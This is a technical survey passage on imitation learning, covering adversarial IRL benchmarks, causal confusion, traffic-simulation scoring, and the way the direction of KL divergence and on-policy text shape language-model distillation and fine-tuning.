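FAIRL did far better than cloning. With four trajectories on HalfCheetah, cloning scored −62 and FAIRL 7,924. Adversarial IRL (AIRL), which minimises the reverse KL between occupancy measures, scored 8,043. With 32 trajectories, cloning scored 872, FAIRL 8,302 and AIRL 8,347. The pattern was the same on Ant, Walker and Hopper, though the gap was smaller on Hopper.

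Ghasemipour and colleagues concluded that matching the visited situations contributes most to the advantage over cloning, but this seems slightly too specific. FAIRL also practises in the simulator, which cloning doesn't, and DAgger did as well as either adversarial method (8,418 on HalfCheetah) by matching only actions in situations the learner had reached. A safer reading is that training on the learner's own situations helps greatly, and that matching visits is a way to do this when no expert is available to say what to do in them.

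The experiment didn't settle which direction of KL divergence is better. Ghasemipour and colleagues point out that settling this would require demonstrators with several distinct ways of doing the task.

They also tried replacing the demonstrator with hand-drawn target distributions of the situations to visit. A simulated arm learned to trace a wave on an imaginary cylinder. They then tried to specify a pushing task by drawing lines and points for the arm to visit, but it performed far worse than reinforcement learning does with the task's own reward.

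### Rewards for staying upright, and human demonstrators

Part of the success of adversarial methods had little to do with imitation. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks, with 11 demonstrations per task. They varied over 50 design choices, including how to turn the classifier's output into a reward. If $D$ now denotes the probability that a pair came from the demonstrator, GAIL's reward is $-\ln(1-D)$, which is always positive.

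In Hopper, Walker, Ant and Humanoid, an episode ends early if the robot falls. An always-positive reward adds to the robot's total at every extra step, however badly it imitates. The reward $\ln D$ is always negative, so it encourages the robot to fall over quickly. Orsini and colleagues found that GAIL's reward did much better than the alternatives on tasks of this kind, but that this advantage disappeared when they treated the end of an episode as a situation that the classifier also scores.

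This bias may have inflated GAIL's 2016 scores on those four robots. It can't explain all of GAIL's results, because GAIL also beat cloning on HalfCheetah, where episodes don't end early.

Orsini and colleagues also compared synthetic demonstrations with human ones, which came from people controlling a simulated five-fingered hand to open a door and hammer a nail. With the end-of-episode correction, AIRL's reward worked best on every task with synthetic demonstrations, while GAIL's worked best on the tasks with human ones. On the door task, the learner did better when the classifier compared only situations, not actions.

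The best statistic to match therefore depends partly on who is demonstrating. A person's individual finger movements may be a poor guide to opening a door even when the sequence of hand and door positions is a good one. Two tasks are limited evidence for a general rule about people, but they are enough to cast doubt on rankings of methods based only on synthetic demonstrators, as they usually were.

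Some of the variation between methods also comes from details unrelated to the matching criterion. Rescaling the inputs often changed performance more than the choice of reward or reinforcement-learning algorithm did. Ho and Ermon expected GAIL to learn much faster if it started from a cloned policy, but Orsini and colleagues found very little gain, because the untrained classifier quickly spoiled the policy.

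One way to reduce such differences is to run several criteria on the same trained model. Behaviour foundation models learn many policies for an environment without being given any reward. *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting* (2024) describes the forward-backward version, which learns a compact representation of where each policy will go. A user can then prompt the model with a reward function, a goal or a single demonstration. *Fast Imitation via Behavior Foundation Models* (2024) uses such a model to imitate by cloning, by matching features and by inferring a reward, without new reinforcement learning for any of them. Using the same model makes comparisons cleaner, but it limits every criterion to behaviours that model has learned. Until the refinements in the *Finer* paper, this approach had worked only on toy problems and fairly simple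 movement tasks.

### A changed maze and a disabled ant

In all these tests the imitator worked in the demonstrator's environment. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed the environment after training to test whether AIRL could recover a reward that still worked under a different transition law.

AIRL's classifier has a special form. It compares the policy's action probability with $e^f$, where

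$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

AIRL keeps the function $g$ as its reward, while $h$ is meant to absorb potential shaping, the ambiguity that allowed a reward for pressing button 1 to be mistaken for a reward for being on the ground floor in the lift example. Making $g$ depend only on the situation prevents it from rewarding particular actions. Fu and colleagues proved that if each action has a fixed outcome in a given situation and the true reward also depends only on the situation, an ideal $g$ equals the true reward plus a constant.

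The first test was a maze in which a wall forced the learner to go round on the left. In the changed maze it had to go round on the right. The second was a four-legged "ant" that learned to run, after which Fu and colleagues shrank and disabled its two front legs. Each IRL method learned a reward in the original environment and trained a new policy on it in the changed one. For comparison, GAIL's policy went into the changed environment as it was. These are the average scores over five runs in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*:

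| What the researchers transferred | Changed maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL's policy, copied | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| AIRL reward that may depend on actions | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL reward on situations only | −8.8 | 130.3 |
| The true reward | −8.5 | 315.5 |

The copied policy was at a disadvantage because it had no practice in the changed environment. But a policy trained in the changed maze on the AIRL reward that could depend on actions had all the practice it needed and still did no better, because that reward favoured the old route, which the wall now blocked. This is good evidence that inferring a reward isn't enough and that the form of the reward matters.

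An agent trained on the reward that depended only on situations almost solved the maze. In the ant task, this reward led to a score about 41% as high as the true reward did, and the ant crawled forward on its hind legs, a gait that never appeared in the demonstrations.

The restriction lowered performance in the original environments. On HalfCheetah, AIRL scored 1,840 when its reward could depend on actions and 892 when it couldn't. A designer who rules out rewards for actions assumes that the demonstrator's goal doesn't depend on them. That assumption suited a maze with a target, but it would be wrong for a demonstrator who cares how the job is done.

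Later researchers had mixed success with these tests. The *f-IRL* team couldn't reproduce AIRL's published performance on the ant, though their method taught the disabled ant to crawl. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports a variant that failed to relearn on an altered ant, and suggests that the original test may have been easier because of how the ant's legs were changed.

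*On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces some failures to the reinforcement-learning algorithm used while AIRL infers the reward. In one group of tests, rewards learned with the PPO algorithm transferred well, while those learned with SAC transferred poorly. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion and recommends inferring the reward with PPO, then training on it with SAC in the new environment. So the theorem about an ideal $g$ doesn't guarantee that a given training run will find it.

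### The brake light

An imitator can also fail in an unchanged environment because it has learned the wrong cause of the demonstrator's actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a cloner that sees a car's dashboard as well as the road. A dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes, and the cloner learns to brake when the light is on.

Suppose the recordings have 10 frames a second, and the driver brakes for 3 seconds once in every 30. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong on two frames in every 300, the one where braking starts and the one where it ends, so it matches the driver 99.3% of the time. But a cloner that follows this rule and sets off with the light off never brakes.

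Testing on held-out recordings won't reveal the problem, because the light predicts braking just as well in them. The problem appears only when the cloner drives, because the light then depends on the cloner's own braking.

de Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in a simple car-climbing task, Hopper and three Atari games by showing the learner its previous action. Cloners with and without this extra input learned from the same demonstrations and had almost no error on held-out data. The ones with the extra input either needed many more demonstrations to reach the same reward or never reached it. In the game Pong, they had the lower held-out error and still played worse.

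They found the same pattern in an earlier driving experiment by other researchers, in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Giving the learner its past positions lowered its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 0.989 to 0.834. But the distance driven fell from 269 to 145, and average collisions rose from 3.4 to 6.5, although collisions varied a lot. Anyone who chose between the two learners by how well each matched recorded actions would have chosen the worse driver.

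Their remedy starts with one network that can work with any subset of its inputs switched off. They run it with different subsets and use the total reward from each run to find out which inputs matter. In the car-climbing task and Hopper, this found the right inputs in tens of runs. GAIL also overcame the problem on Hopper, after about 1,500 runs, but did no better than chance on the Atari games.

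Those total rewards give information about the demonstrator's goal that an ordinary imitator doesn't have. De Haan and colleagues also tried asking the demonstrator what to do in selected situations. This helped in the two smaller tasks, with far fewer questions than DAgger needed, but didn't help on Atari. They suspected that agreeing with an expert is an imperfect stand-in for earning reward.

### Latching onto one's own mistakes

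Sometimes the learner's inputs don't include the cause of the demonstrator's action. For example, a human driver may know that a street is icy when the car's cameras don't show it. Engineers often respond by giving the learner a history of recent situations and actions, so that it can work out what it can't see. The learner may then just repeat its last action, which researchers call *latching*.

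Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, explain why with a five-lever game in which the same lever is correct throughout. The demonstrator knows which lever it is and pulls it most of the time. The learner doesn't know, but after each pull it sees a "right" or "wrong" signal, which is sometimes inaccurate.

Suppose the demonstrator pulls the correct lever 90% of the time and the signal is accurate 80% of the time. The learner starts by pulling lever 1 at random and receives the signal "wrong". A learner trained only on recordings treats its own pull as if the demonstrator had made it. The demonstrator would be 36 times as likely to pull lever 1 if it were correct as if another particular lever were. The "wrong" signal is only 4 times as likely if lever 1 is incorrect as if it is correct. The probability the learner assigns to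 lever 1 being correct therefore rises from 20% to 69%, despite the signal.

A learner that treats the pull as its own guess doesn't count it as evidence and uses only the signal. The probability it assigns to lever 1 drops to about 6%.

In the worst cases, the off-policy learner kept pulling its original lever for all 2,000 steps, so it was right only in the one game in five where its first guess was correct. The on-policy learner eventually matched the demonstrator whenever the signal carried any information. A slight change in either error rate could decide whether the off-policy learner succeeded or failed completely. A more error-prone demonstrator could help it, because each pull then counted as weaker evidence.

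Swamy and colleagues then gave HalfCheetah a target speed that the demonstrator could see, while the learner could see only whether it was running too fast or too slowly. Adding five steps of history made cloning worse on average but did not sharply reduce DAgger's performance. The results were similar for an ant whose target speed became visible only after 200 steps. They also prove that on-policy learners can match the demonstrator's long-run average if the history eventually reveals what is hidden and early mistakes don't do permanent damage.

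Researchers disagree about whether the brake light and latching are one problem. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats them as one problem with a hidden cause, such as a road hazard, that affects both the braking and the light. Others blame the feedback from the learner's own actions. These explanations suggest different fixes, either choosing better inputs or letting the learner practise.

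Most newer fixes are specific to one kind of case. *GABRIL* (2025), for example, steers a cloner towards the relevant part of the image using records of where human demonstrators looked. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists more recent cases, including robots that link their actions to the camera angle and ignore the instruction. It argues that nobody has shown that any of the specific fixes works on another kind of case, and that the general remedy, asking the demonstrator during training, takes a lot of resources.

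### Scoring simulated drivers on human statistics

The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge makes the choice of statistics explicit. It seeks realistic simulated traffic, which a developer might use to test a self-driving car. Each entry gets a map and about one second of recorded traffic, and must simulate the next eight seconds for up to 128 road users. It does this 32 times per scene, so the challenge can compare what really happened with a range of simulated futures (*Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, 2025).

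*ECoSim* (2026) describes the score as a combination of nine features in three groups: motion, such as speed and acceleration; interaction, such as collisions and the distance to the nearest object; and road position, such as leaving the road. For each feature $j$ and time step $t$, the 32 futures give an estimated distribution $\hat p_{j,t}$. If the real road user had the value $x_{j,t}$, the score is essentially

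$$m_j = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \hat p_{j,t}(x_{j,t})\Big), \qquad M = \sum_j w_j\,\bar m_j,$$

where $n$ is the number of usable steps, $\bar m_j$ averages over road users and scenes, and the weights $w_j$ add up to 1. If half the futures put a car's speed in the same narrow range as its real speed, the estimated probability for that step is about 0.5.

This metric is stricter than matching feature moments, because a simulator has to match the spread of each feature in each scene as well as its average. But the metric scores each feature separately, so it can miss unrealistic combinations, such as a speed that is normal on its own but odd for the distance to the car ahead.

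Like forward KL, the score penalizes behaviour that people don't show only lightly, because it depends on the probability given to what people really did. If a simulated car crashes in 2 of its 32 futures and the real car didn't crash, the real outcome still has a probability of about 30/32. The collision component is then about 0.94 out of 1, even though a driver who crashes on one trip in 16 is very unsafe.

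The score also does not measure whether a driver reaches their destination. It covers only selected road users, and *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) notes that the selection favours those with long, clean recordings. That paper adds separate measures of abnormal events for all moving road users.

### Training drivers on their own driving

Most traffic models are first trained by a form of cloning, in which they learn to predict each road user's next movement from recordings. Many recent ones then train on their own simulated driving. In closed-loop fine-tuning, for instance, the model drives in simulation and learns to steer back towards the recorded route. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation* adds a stage of reinforcement learning after that.

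On the 2025 test, a baseline that keeps everything moving at constant velocity scored 0.40. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) reports 0.7145 for a model with no closed-loop fine-tuning, and says that models trained in closed loop or built to predict movement tokens mostly lead the ranking. The model's remaining gap is mostly in collisions and leaving the road, the failures one would expect if small errors built up over eight seconds. The leading models differ in other ways too, so the ranking doesn't isolate the effect of closed-loop training.

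*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compares drivers trained by self-play with a cloned model. In self-play, copies of a driver learn from reward by driving among one another, without imitating anyone. These drivers scored 0.68 and fell furthest short on human-like motion and interaction. Adding a penalty for departing from human behaviour raised the score to 0.725, and more human data hardly changed it. The cloned model, with closed-loop fine-tuning on 52 days of human driving, scored highest, at 0.755, but it collided more and completed its task less often than the self-play drivers.

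So the most human-like driver by this score was worse at two things that human drivers surely care about. This is acceptable in a challenge about realistic traffic, because a test of a self-driving car should include other people's mistakes, but it makes the score a poor way to choose a driver. The 0.68 for self-play also suggests that much of the score measures competent driving of any kind, which traffic and roads constrain heavily.

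*RLFTSim* (2026) uses the Waymo score itself as the reward for reinforcement learning on the model's own driving. The paper reports better realism than ordinary imitation, using a version of the score that gives a less noisy training signal. But once developers train on the score, a higher score is weaker evidence of realism in general, so independent measures such as the rate of abnormal events matter more.

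RLFTSim also explains why replaying recordings isn't enough. A replayed car matches the human record perfectly but can't react, so if the car under test brakes where the original car didn't, the replayed car behind may drive into it.

### Skill in the same environment, intent in a changed one

Fu and colleagues wrote that one could regard the standard imitation benchmarks as "testing on the training set". Papers on new methods still often report scores on these benchmarks. *SD2AIL* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025), for example, reports an average score of 3,441 on Hopper, 89 more than the previous best method in its comparison. Such a result is evidence that a learner can reproduce a skill from few demonstrations, but it is little evidence of whether the learner would pursue the same goal with a shorter leg or on a slope.

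The brake-light and lever experiments are somewhat harder tests, because the learner's own actions take it into situations that the recordings don't cover. But the rules of the environment stay the same, and an imitator could pass by basing its actions on the right causes, without representing any goal.

The maze and ant experiments test more of the demonstrator's intent. They were possible because Fu and colleagues knew the true reward and could score behaviour that no demonstrator had shown. Researchers have no such reward for human drivers. To score an imitator trained on summer driving when it drives on snow, they would need recordings of the same people driving on snow, or some other way to find out what those people were trying to do.

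## Language models trained to match a teacher token by token

A teacher language model can give its probability for every possible next token after any text, unlike a human driver, who can't tell an engineer how likely he was to swerve left. Developers can therefore choose the direction of KL divergence separately from the text on which they compare teacher and student, whereas many experiments in simulated control changed both at once.

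Let $\pi_E$ be the teacher, $\pi$ the student, and $s_t$ the prompt plus the response $y$ up to just before token $y_t$. SFT raises the probability of each token in the teacher's text:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_E}\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid s_t).$$

It needs only text, so the teacher can be a person. Off-policy distillation uses the same text but compares the two models' full probabilities at every position:

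$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{off}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_E}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_E(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\big).$$

On-policy distillation, in its usual form, has the student write the text and reverses the KL:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{on}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_E(\cdot \mid s_t)\big).$$

With unlimited text, SFT and off-policy distillation have the same optimal student, because their losses differ only by the teacher's own entropy, which the student can't change. But distillation provides more information at each position. Suppose a teacher advising someone on how to take a tablet has written "Take it with", and gives "food" a probability of 60%, "water" 38% and "alcohol" 2%. Distillation trains the student on all three probabilities, while SFT trains it on only one of the words, and the same sentence may never appear again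 with a different one.

On-policy training usually treats the text the student has already written as fixed, so the update for a token ignores any later mismatches with the teacher that the token causes. This makes the method more like DAgger than GAIL, which takes an action's later consequences into account. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, explain why developers accept this. Counting later mismatches would match the KL between whole responses more closely, but the worst-case bound on the variance of the updates would grow with the fourth power of the response's length instead of the square.

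### Three tokens and two students

Suppose two imperfect students are available to finish the sentence about the tablet.

| | "food" | "water" | "alcohol" | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 60% | 38% | 2% | | |
| Broad student | 45% | 30% | 25% | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Narrow student | 90% | 8% | 2% | 0.35 | 0.24 |

Forward KL selects the broad student, which recommends alcohol one time in four. It weights each token by the teacher's probability, which is only 2% for "alcohol", so that token has little effect on the sum. Reverse KL uses the student's probability, which is 25% for the broad student, so "alcohol" alone adds 0.63 to that student's divergence. Reverse KL therefore selects the narrow student, which is safer but rarely mentions water.

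*Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) shows that the two directions train a student in nearly the same way once it is close to the teacher. The choice between them matters for students that start far from the teacher or can't get close to it.

### Diversity

Zucchet and Linderman measured diversity by entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens. They prove that a student trained to a local optimum of forward KL has, on average, exactly this much entropy:

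$$\text{student's entropy} = \text{teacher's entropy} + \text{remaining forward KL}.$$

Where the student can't match the teacher, it spreads probability too widely, like the broad student in the table. The result also applies to SFT and ordinary pretraining, where it means that a model's average entropy on its training data equals its training loss. The OLMo 2 and Pythia model families fit this closely. SFT can still make a model's outputs less varied, because the answers in fine-tuning data tend to vary little.

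Reverse KL usually lowers the student's entropy. To separate its effect from that of on-policy text, Zucchet and Linderman trained a 0.6-billion-parameter student on maths problems, using each direction of KL with each source of text. With all three teachers, forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it. On-policy text raised entropy slightly, and its effect was a third to a half as large as the effect of KL direction. So when on-policy distillation makes a student's answers less varied, reverse KL is mainly responsible.

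They ran each combination only once, and entropy isn't a measure of skill.

### New facts and old skills

Zhu, An and colleagues (2026) tested skill directly in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*. In self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the student that also sees the correct answer in its prompt. Their off-policy version compares the two copies at each token of the correct answer, while an earlier on-policy version compares them on text the student writes.

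The models had to learn either to call software tools or to answer questions about news from after their original training. The news test used different wording from the training questions, so memorising sentences wasn't enough. These are the results, in per cent, for one model with 3 billion parameters. The last column is the average score on five general tests after the news training.

| Training | News questions | Tool use | General tests |
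|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 34.0 | 64.4 |
| SFT | 36.8 | 60.8 | 57.4 |
| Off-policy self-distillation, forward KL | 38.0 | 66.3 | 57.9 |
| Off-policy self-distillation, reverse KL | 11.0 | 55.7 | not reported |
| On-policy self-distillation, forward KL | 10.3 | 55.7 | 59.7 |

Reversing the KL lowered the score by 27 points on the news questions and by about 11 on tool use, where the test had only 97 items. Switching to the student's own text lowered both scores by about the same amounts. The direction of the KL and the source of the text therefore mattered about equally for learning in this experiment, though direction may matter more for diversity.

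The mathematics suggests why reverse KL is so poor at teaching facts. Training adjusts a score for each token, which the model then turns into probabilities. The two divergences push the score of token $a$ upwards by

$$\text{forward: } \pi_E(a) - \pi(a), \qquad \text{reverse: } \pi(a)\left[\log\frac{\pi_E(a)}{\pi(a)} + \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_E)\right].$$

If the teacher gives the right name a probability of 90% and the student gives it one in a million, forward KL's push towards that name is 0.9. Reverse KL's push is about 0.000016 if the two models agree on the relative odds of all the other names. Optimisers rescale these numbers, which makes the difference smaller in practice, but a student trained with reverse KL still hardly learns to say what it almost never says. On-policy text has a similar weakness. The student rarely writes the new fact, so the teacher has few chances to build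 on it.

The last column shows how much the model forgot. On-policy training preserved the most, but mainly because the model learned so little about the news. The tool-use experiments make a fairer comparison. On a model with 4 billion parameters, SFT and on-policy training reached similar tool-use scores (62.9% and 60.8%). The average on the general tests fell from 62.0% to 57.0% after SFT and to 60.4% after on-policy training. On-policy training also forgot less than SFT on two of the other three models, but more on the largest (8 billion parameters).

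SFT on a few hundred correct answers about current events also changed how the models handled unrelated questions. All three models lost between 16 and 22 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model prefers true answers over common misconceptions. Off-policy self-distillation caused a similar drop, while models trained on-policy lost at most 5 points. The test compares the probabilities of prewritten answers, so part of the drop may reflect a new preference in style.

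### Where on-policy teaching breaks down

DAgger works when the demonstrator can recover from the learner's mistakes, which a language-model teacher may not be able to do. In *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (Liu, Lou and colleagues, 2026), a small student wrote the opening of a solution to a competition maths problem and a much larger teacher finished it. The longer the student's opening, the less confident the teacher was about the next token and the less often it reached the right answer. The teacher stayed more confident when continuing its own text. Some of the lost accuracy may simply come from mistakes in the opening, which leave the teacher a harder problem.

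The loss of confidence matters because a teacher that assigns all tokens about the same probability doesn't show the student which to prefer. Liu and colleagues argue that the student then just reinforces its existing preferences. Minimising the exact objective should instead flatten the student's distribution, since reverse KL from a flat teacher is smallest for a flat student. Either way, the student learns nothing useful. In their experiments, raising the maximum length of the student's text from 3,000 to 9,000 tokens improved results, 16,000 made little further difference, and 39,000 made them worse.

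Their remedy gives the student extra reward for tokens after which the teacher's predictions are confident. This improved a 7-billion-parameter student by an average of 2.6 points on six maths and programming tests. But rewarding confidence is risky. Fu and colleagues found a student stuck repeating itself while the teacher gave each repeated token a high probability, because text that has already repeated itself is likely to do so again. Adding up the mismatch over the whole response would hardly help, because each repeated token adds almost nothing to the total.

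Before distillation, Fu and colleagues' student averaged 28.2% on five maths tests, and its teacher 56.0%. Standard on-policy distillation, which compared the two models only on the token the student wrote, raised the student to 36.4%. Comparing them over several of the teacher's most likely tokens raised it to 41.7%. Part of the standard method's problem was that the two models split certain markers, such as the one that opens a passage of reasoning, into different pieces, so the teacher penalised correct text. Ignoring such tokens raised the standard method's result to 40.7%.

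A better teacher doesn't guarantee a closer match either. In *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared teachers larger than the student with teachers made by training the student further with reinforcement learning. With the further-trained teachers, on-policy distillation removed 96% of the mismatch on average, and the students closed more than 70% of the accuracy gap. With the larger teachers, it removed only 25%, and the students closed between 13% and 48% of the gap. Starting with SFT on the teacher's answers didn't help in the two cases they tried. They found that the training signal weakened early but didn't establish why.

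The student that matched its teacher most closely didn't improve the most, though, so a closer match doesn't necessarily mean more learning. One of the larger teachers raised its student's accuracy by 22.8 points, more than any other teacher in the study, while most of the other runs with larger teachers removed half of the mismatch or less.

### Imitating people who make mistakes

Human demonstrators make mistakes, and an exact copy makes them too. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) studied this in chess. If a model learns from many players in the same positions and matches them perfectly, its move probabilities are the average of theirs. Its expected result is then also an average of theirs, so it can't be better than the best player's.

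A language model can do better than the people it imitates if it doesn't sample directly from the probabilities it learned. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the model favours likely tokens when it writes. At 1 it uses the learned probabilities, and near 0 it almost always picks the most likely token. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in some position, and the rest are split evenly among six different blunders. A model that has learned these frequencies plays the best move 40% of the time at temperature 1, but practically every time near 0, because each blunder has a probability of only 10%.

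Zhang and colleagues trained models on records of online games, in which the only information about which moves were good was the result of each game. Models trained only on players rated up to 1000, or up to 1300, played at about 1500 when the temperature was close to 0. Most of the improvement came from a small share of positions where avoiding a blunder mattered a lot. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, probably because stronger players' moves vary less, so their mistakes cancel out less.

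Choosing a model's most likely output can make it more accurate than the people it imitates, but this depends on those people making different mistakes. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, by Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), simulates 100 experts who each know only 20% of the facts about an invented world and are wrong at random about the rest. A model trained on their writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0, but close to 20% at temperature 1. If 60% of chess players fall into the same trap, however, a model that picks the most likely move falls into it every time, while a faithful copy would do so only 60% of the time. Abreu and colleagues point out that non-experts often share misconceptions. A model can still do well on such topics if the people who understand them write about them more than everyone else does.

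A model that learns to match people's choices and then takes the most common one can serve their aim better than they do, even though nobody specified the aim. This corrects random slips but makes systematic mistakes worse. It can also go wrong when people disagree and nobody is mistaken. If 55% of people would give one answer to a moral question and 45% another, a model at temperature 0 never gives the second.

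The temperature also affects how we should judge the broad student in the tablet example. At temperature 1 it recommends alcohol a quarter of the time, but at temperature 0 it always outputs "food". Lowering the temperature after training can therefore avoid some of the harm from forward KL, but it also loses the diversity that forward KL preserved.

### The reward inside supervised fine-tuning

None of these methods explicitly infers the teacher's goals. Li and colleagues argue that SFT does so implicitly, because it coincides with inverse Q-learning, an IRL method that learns action values and derives a reward from them.

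A language model computes a score $Q(s,a)$ for each possible next token. If $V(s) = \log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$, the model's log-probability for a token is $\log\pi(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$. Without discounting, the reward that these scores imply for a token is $r(s_t,a_t) = Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_{t+1})$, the value of choosing it minus the value still to come. Inverse Q-learning makes the demonstrator's total reward as large as possible compared with the value of the starting point:

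$$J(Q) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrations}}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\big(Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_{t+1})\big) - V(s_0)\Big].$$

Adding and subtracting $V(s_t)$ at each step turns the sum into $\sum_t \log\pi(a_t \mid s_t) + V(s_0) - V(s_H)$. The value at the end of the response, $V(s_H)$, is zero, and $V(s_0)$ cancels. This leaves the total log-probability of the demonstration, which is what SFT maximises. The proof requires that rewards are not discounted, that choosing a token always just appends it to the text, and that the method does not penalise complicated rewards.

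It follows that

$$\log\pi(a_t \mid s_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

so the log-probabilities are the reward plus potential shaping. This is elegant, but it doesn't mean that SFT has discovered the demonstrator's goal. Adding a constant to all of a model's scores in one situation changes $r$ without changing any probability. The recordings therefore leave the reward as ambiguous as Cao and colleagues' theorem says it must be. The shaping is harmless while the model only appends tokens. If a tool or a user also responds, the shaping can depend on how they used to respond, and a change in their behaviour could then make the reward misleading, as rewiring the lift did.

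Li and colleagues also used the log-probabilities as a reward for further training on the model's own answers. This reward alone did no better than SFT on most tests and often did worse. Log-probabilities are never positive, so shorter answers tend to get higher totals. The method worked once they subtracted the log-probabilities of a checkpoint saved halfway through SFT. The difference rewards the model for what it learned in the second half. A GPT-4o judge then preferred the new model's answers to the SFT model's in 55% to 67% of comparisons, across four models and three sets of prompts.

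In one example, an overtime pay calculation was altered to multiply by 2.2 instead of 1.2. The reward dropped at the wrong digit and barely changed at most of the others. This helps locate errors, but the equivalence proof does not include the subtraction that made the reward work.

### Why it can help to learn a reward first

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) study language models trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers. A developer can train the model directly to make the preferred answers more likely, or can first train a reward model, which scores whole answers, and then use those scores to train the language model on its own answers. They ask why the second, less direct method should ever work better.

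Training a reward model first, then using it to score the language model's own answers, can't add information about what people prefer. The reward model is trained only on the preference data, and the language model's answers contain no new human judgements. Swamy and colleagues prove that this method and training directly on the preference data lead to the same model if the reward model and the language model can represent exactly the same preferences and training finds the true optimum. Yet when they trained models to summarise text, using a reward model gave clearly better results, even with the same data, starting model and optimiser.

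Their explanation is that judging an answer is often simpler than producing one. In their maze example, a few routes that reach the exit, each preferred to any failed attempt, are enough to teach a reward, whereas learning a policy directly requires evidence about which way to turn in every cell. If training tends to find simple reward models from little data, the second stage only has to search among policies that are best for some simple reward.

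Swamy and colleagues tested this explanation on tasks where judging should be no easier than producing. In one set of experiments with ordinary summaries, the advantage was 10 to 12 percentage points of comparisons won. For summaries of only two words, it shrank to about 1 point. It disappeared when summaries were scored by their overlap with a particular reference summary, since a judge who knows the reference could write it out. Much smaller reward models also judged ordinary summaries about as well as large ones. These results fit the explanation, but they come from one kind of task, and from preferences rather than demonstrations. Swamy and colleagues expect the same reasoning to apply to SFT.

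The explanation also limits how much the reward inside SFT can help. A language model's scores are action values, and an action value includes everything that follows from choosing a token. Swamy and colleagues point out that learning these values is therefore as hard as learning the policy. The reward that Li and colleagues extract comes from a policy that SFT has already learned in full, so extracting it involves no search for a simple reward. Their improvement over SFT needs another explanation, such as the comparison with the half-trained checkpoint or the model's practice on its own answers.

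## Language models trained to match features of whole responses

A programmer who asks for a bug fix usually wants a small change to the existing code, and the size of a change depends on the whole response. SFT and on-policy distillation compare teacher and student one token at a time, so they control properties like this only indirectly. Three methods from 2026 instead measure features of text the model writes and reward the model when those features resemble a demonstrator's. Energy-based fine-tuning takes its features from inside a language model. VARL trains a classifier on an extract or summary of each response, and PARED uses eight features that its designers named.

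### Features that nobody names

Energy-based fine-tuning (EBFT) comes from Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*. Let $c$ be the text so far, $y$ the demonstrator's continuation, $\hat y$ the model's, and $\phi$ a list of features. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FM}} = \mathbb{E}_{c}\Big[\big\|\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid c)}[\phi(c,\hat y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_E(\cdot \mid c)}[\phi(c,y)]\,\big\|^2\Big].$$

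This is stricter than Abbeel and Ng's feature matching, because the averages have to agree after each piece of text, not just overall. A model that is too formal with half its users and too casual with the other half could match the demonstrator's average formality, but it would have a large loss here.

The data usually contain only one continuation of each text, so the demonstrator's average is unknown. Jelassi and colleagues show that using the single recorded continuation in its place changes the loss only by a constant, which doesn't affect training. The model writes $n$ continuations, and continuation $j$ earns the reward

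$$r_j = \underbrace{2\,\phi(c,\hat y_j)\cdot\phi(c,y)}_{\text{alignment}} \;-\; \underbrace{\frac{2}{n-1}\sum_{j' \ne j}\phi(c,\hat y_j)\cdot\phi(c,\hat y_{j'})}_{\text{diversity}}.$$

The alignment term rewards resemblance to the demonstration, and the diversity term penalises resemblance to the model's other attempts. Suppose people answer a letter formally 70% of the time and casually 30%, with one feature for each style, while the model answers formally 90% of the time. A formal answer gets an average reward of $2(0.7) - 2(0.9) = -0.4$ and a casual one gets $2(0.3) - 2(0.1) = 0.4$, so training makes the model more casual until it answers casually 30% of the time. Without the diversity term, the average rewards would be 1.4 for formal answers and 0.6 for casual ones, and the model would end up always answering formally.

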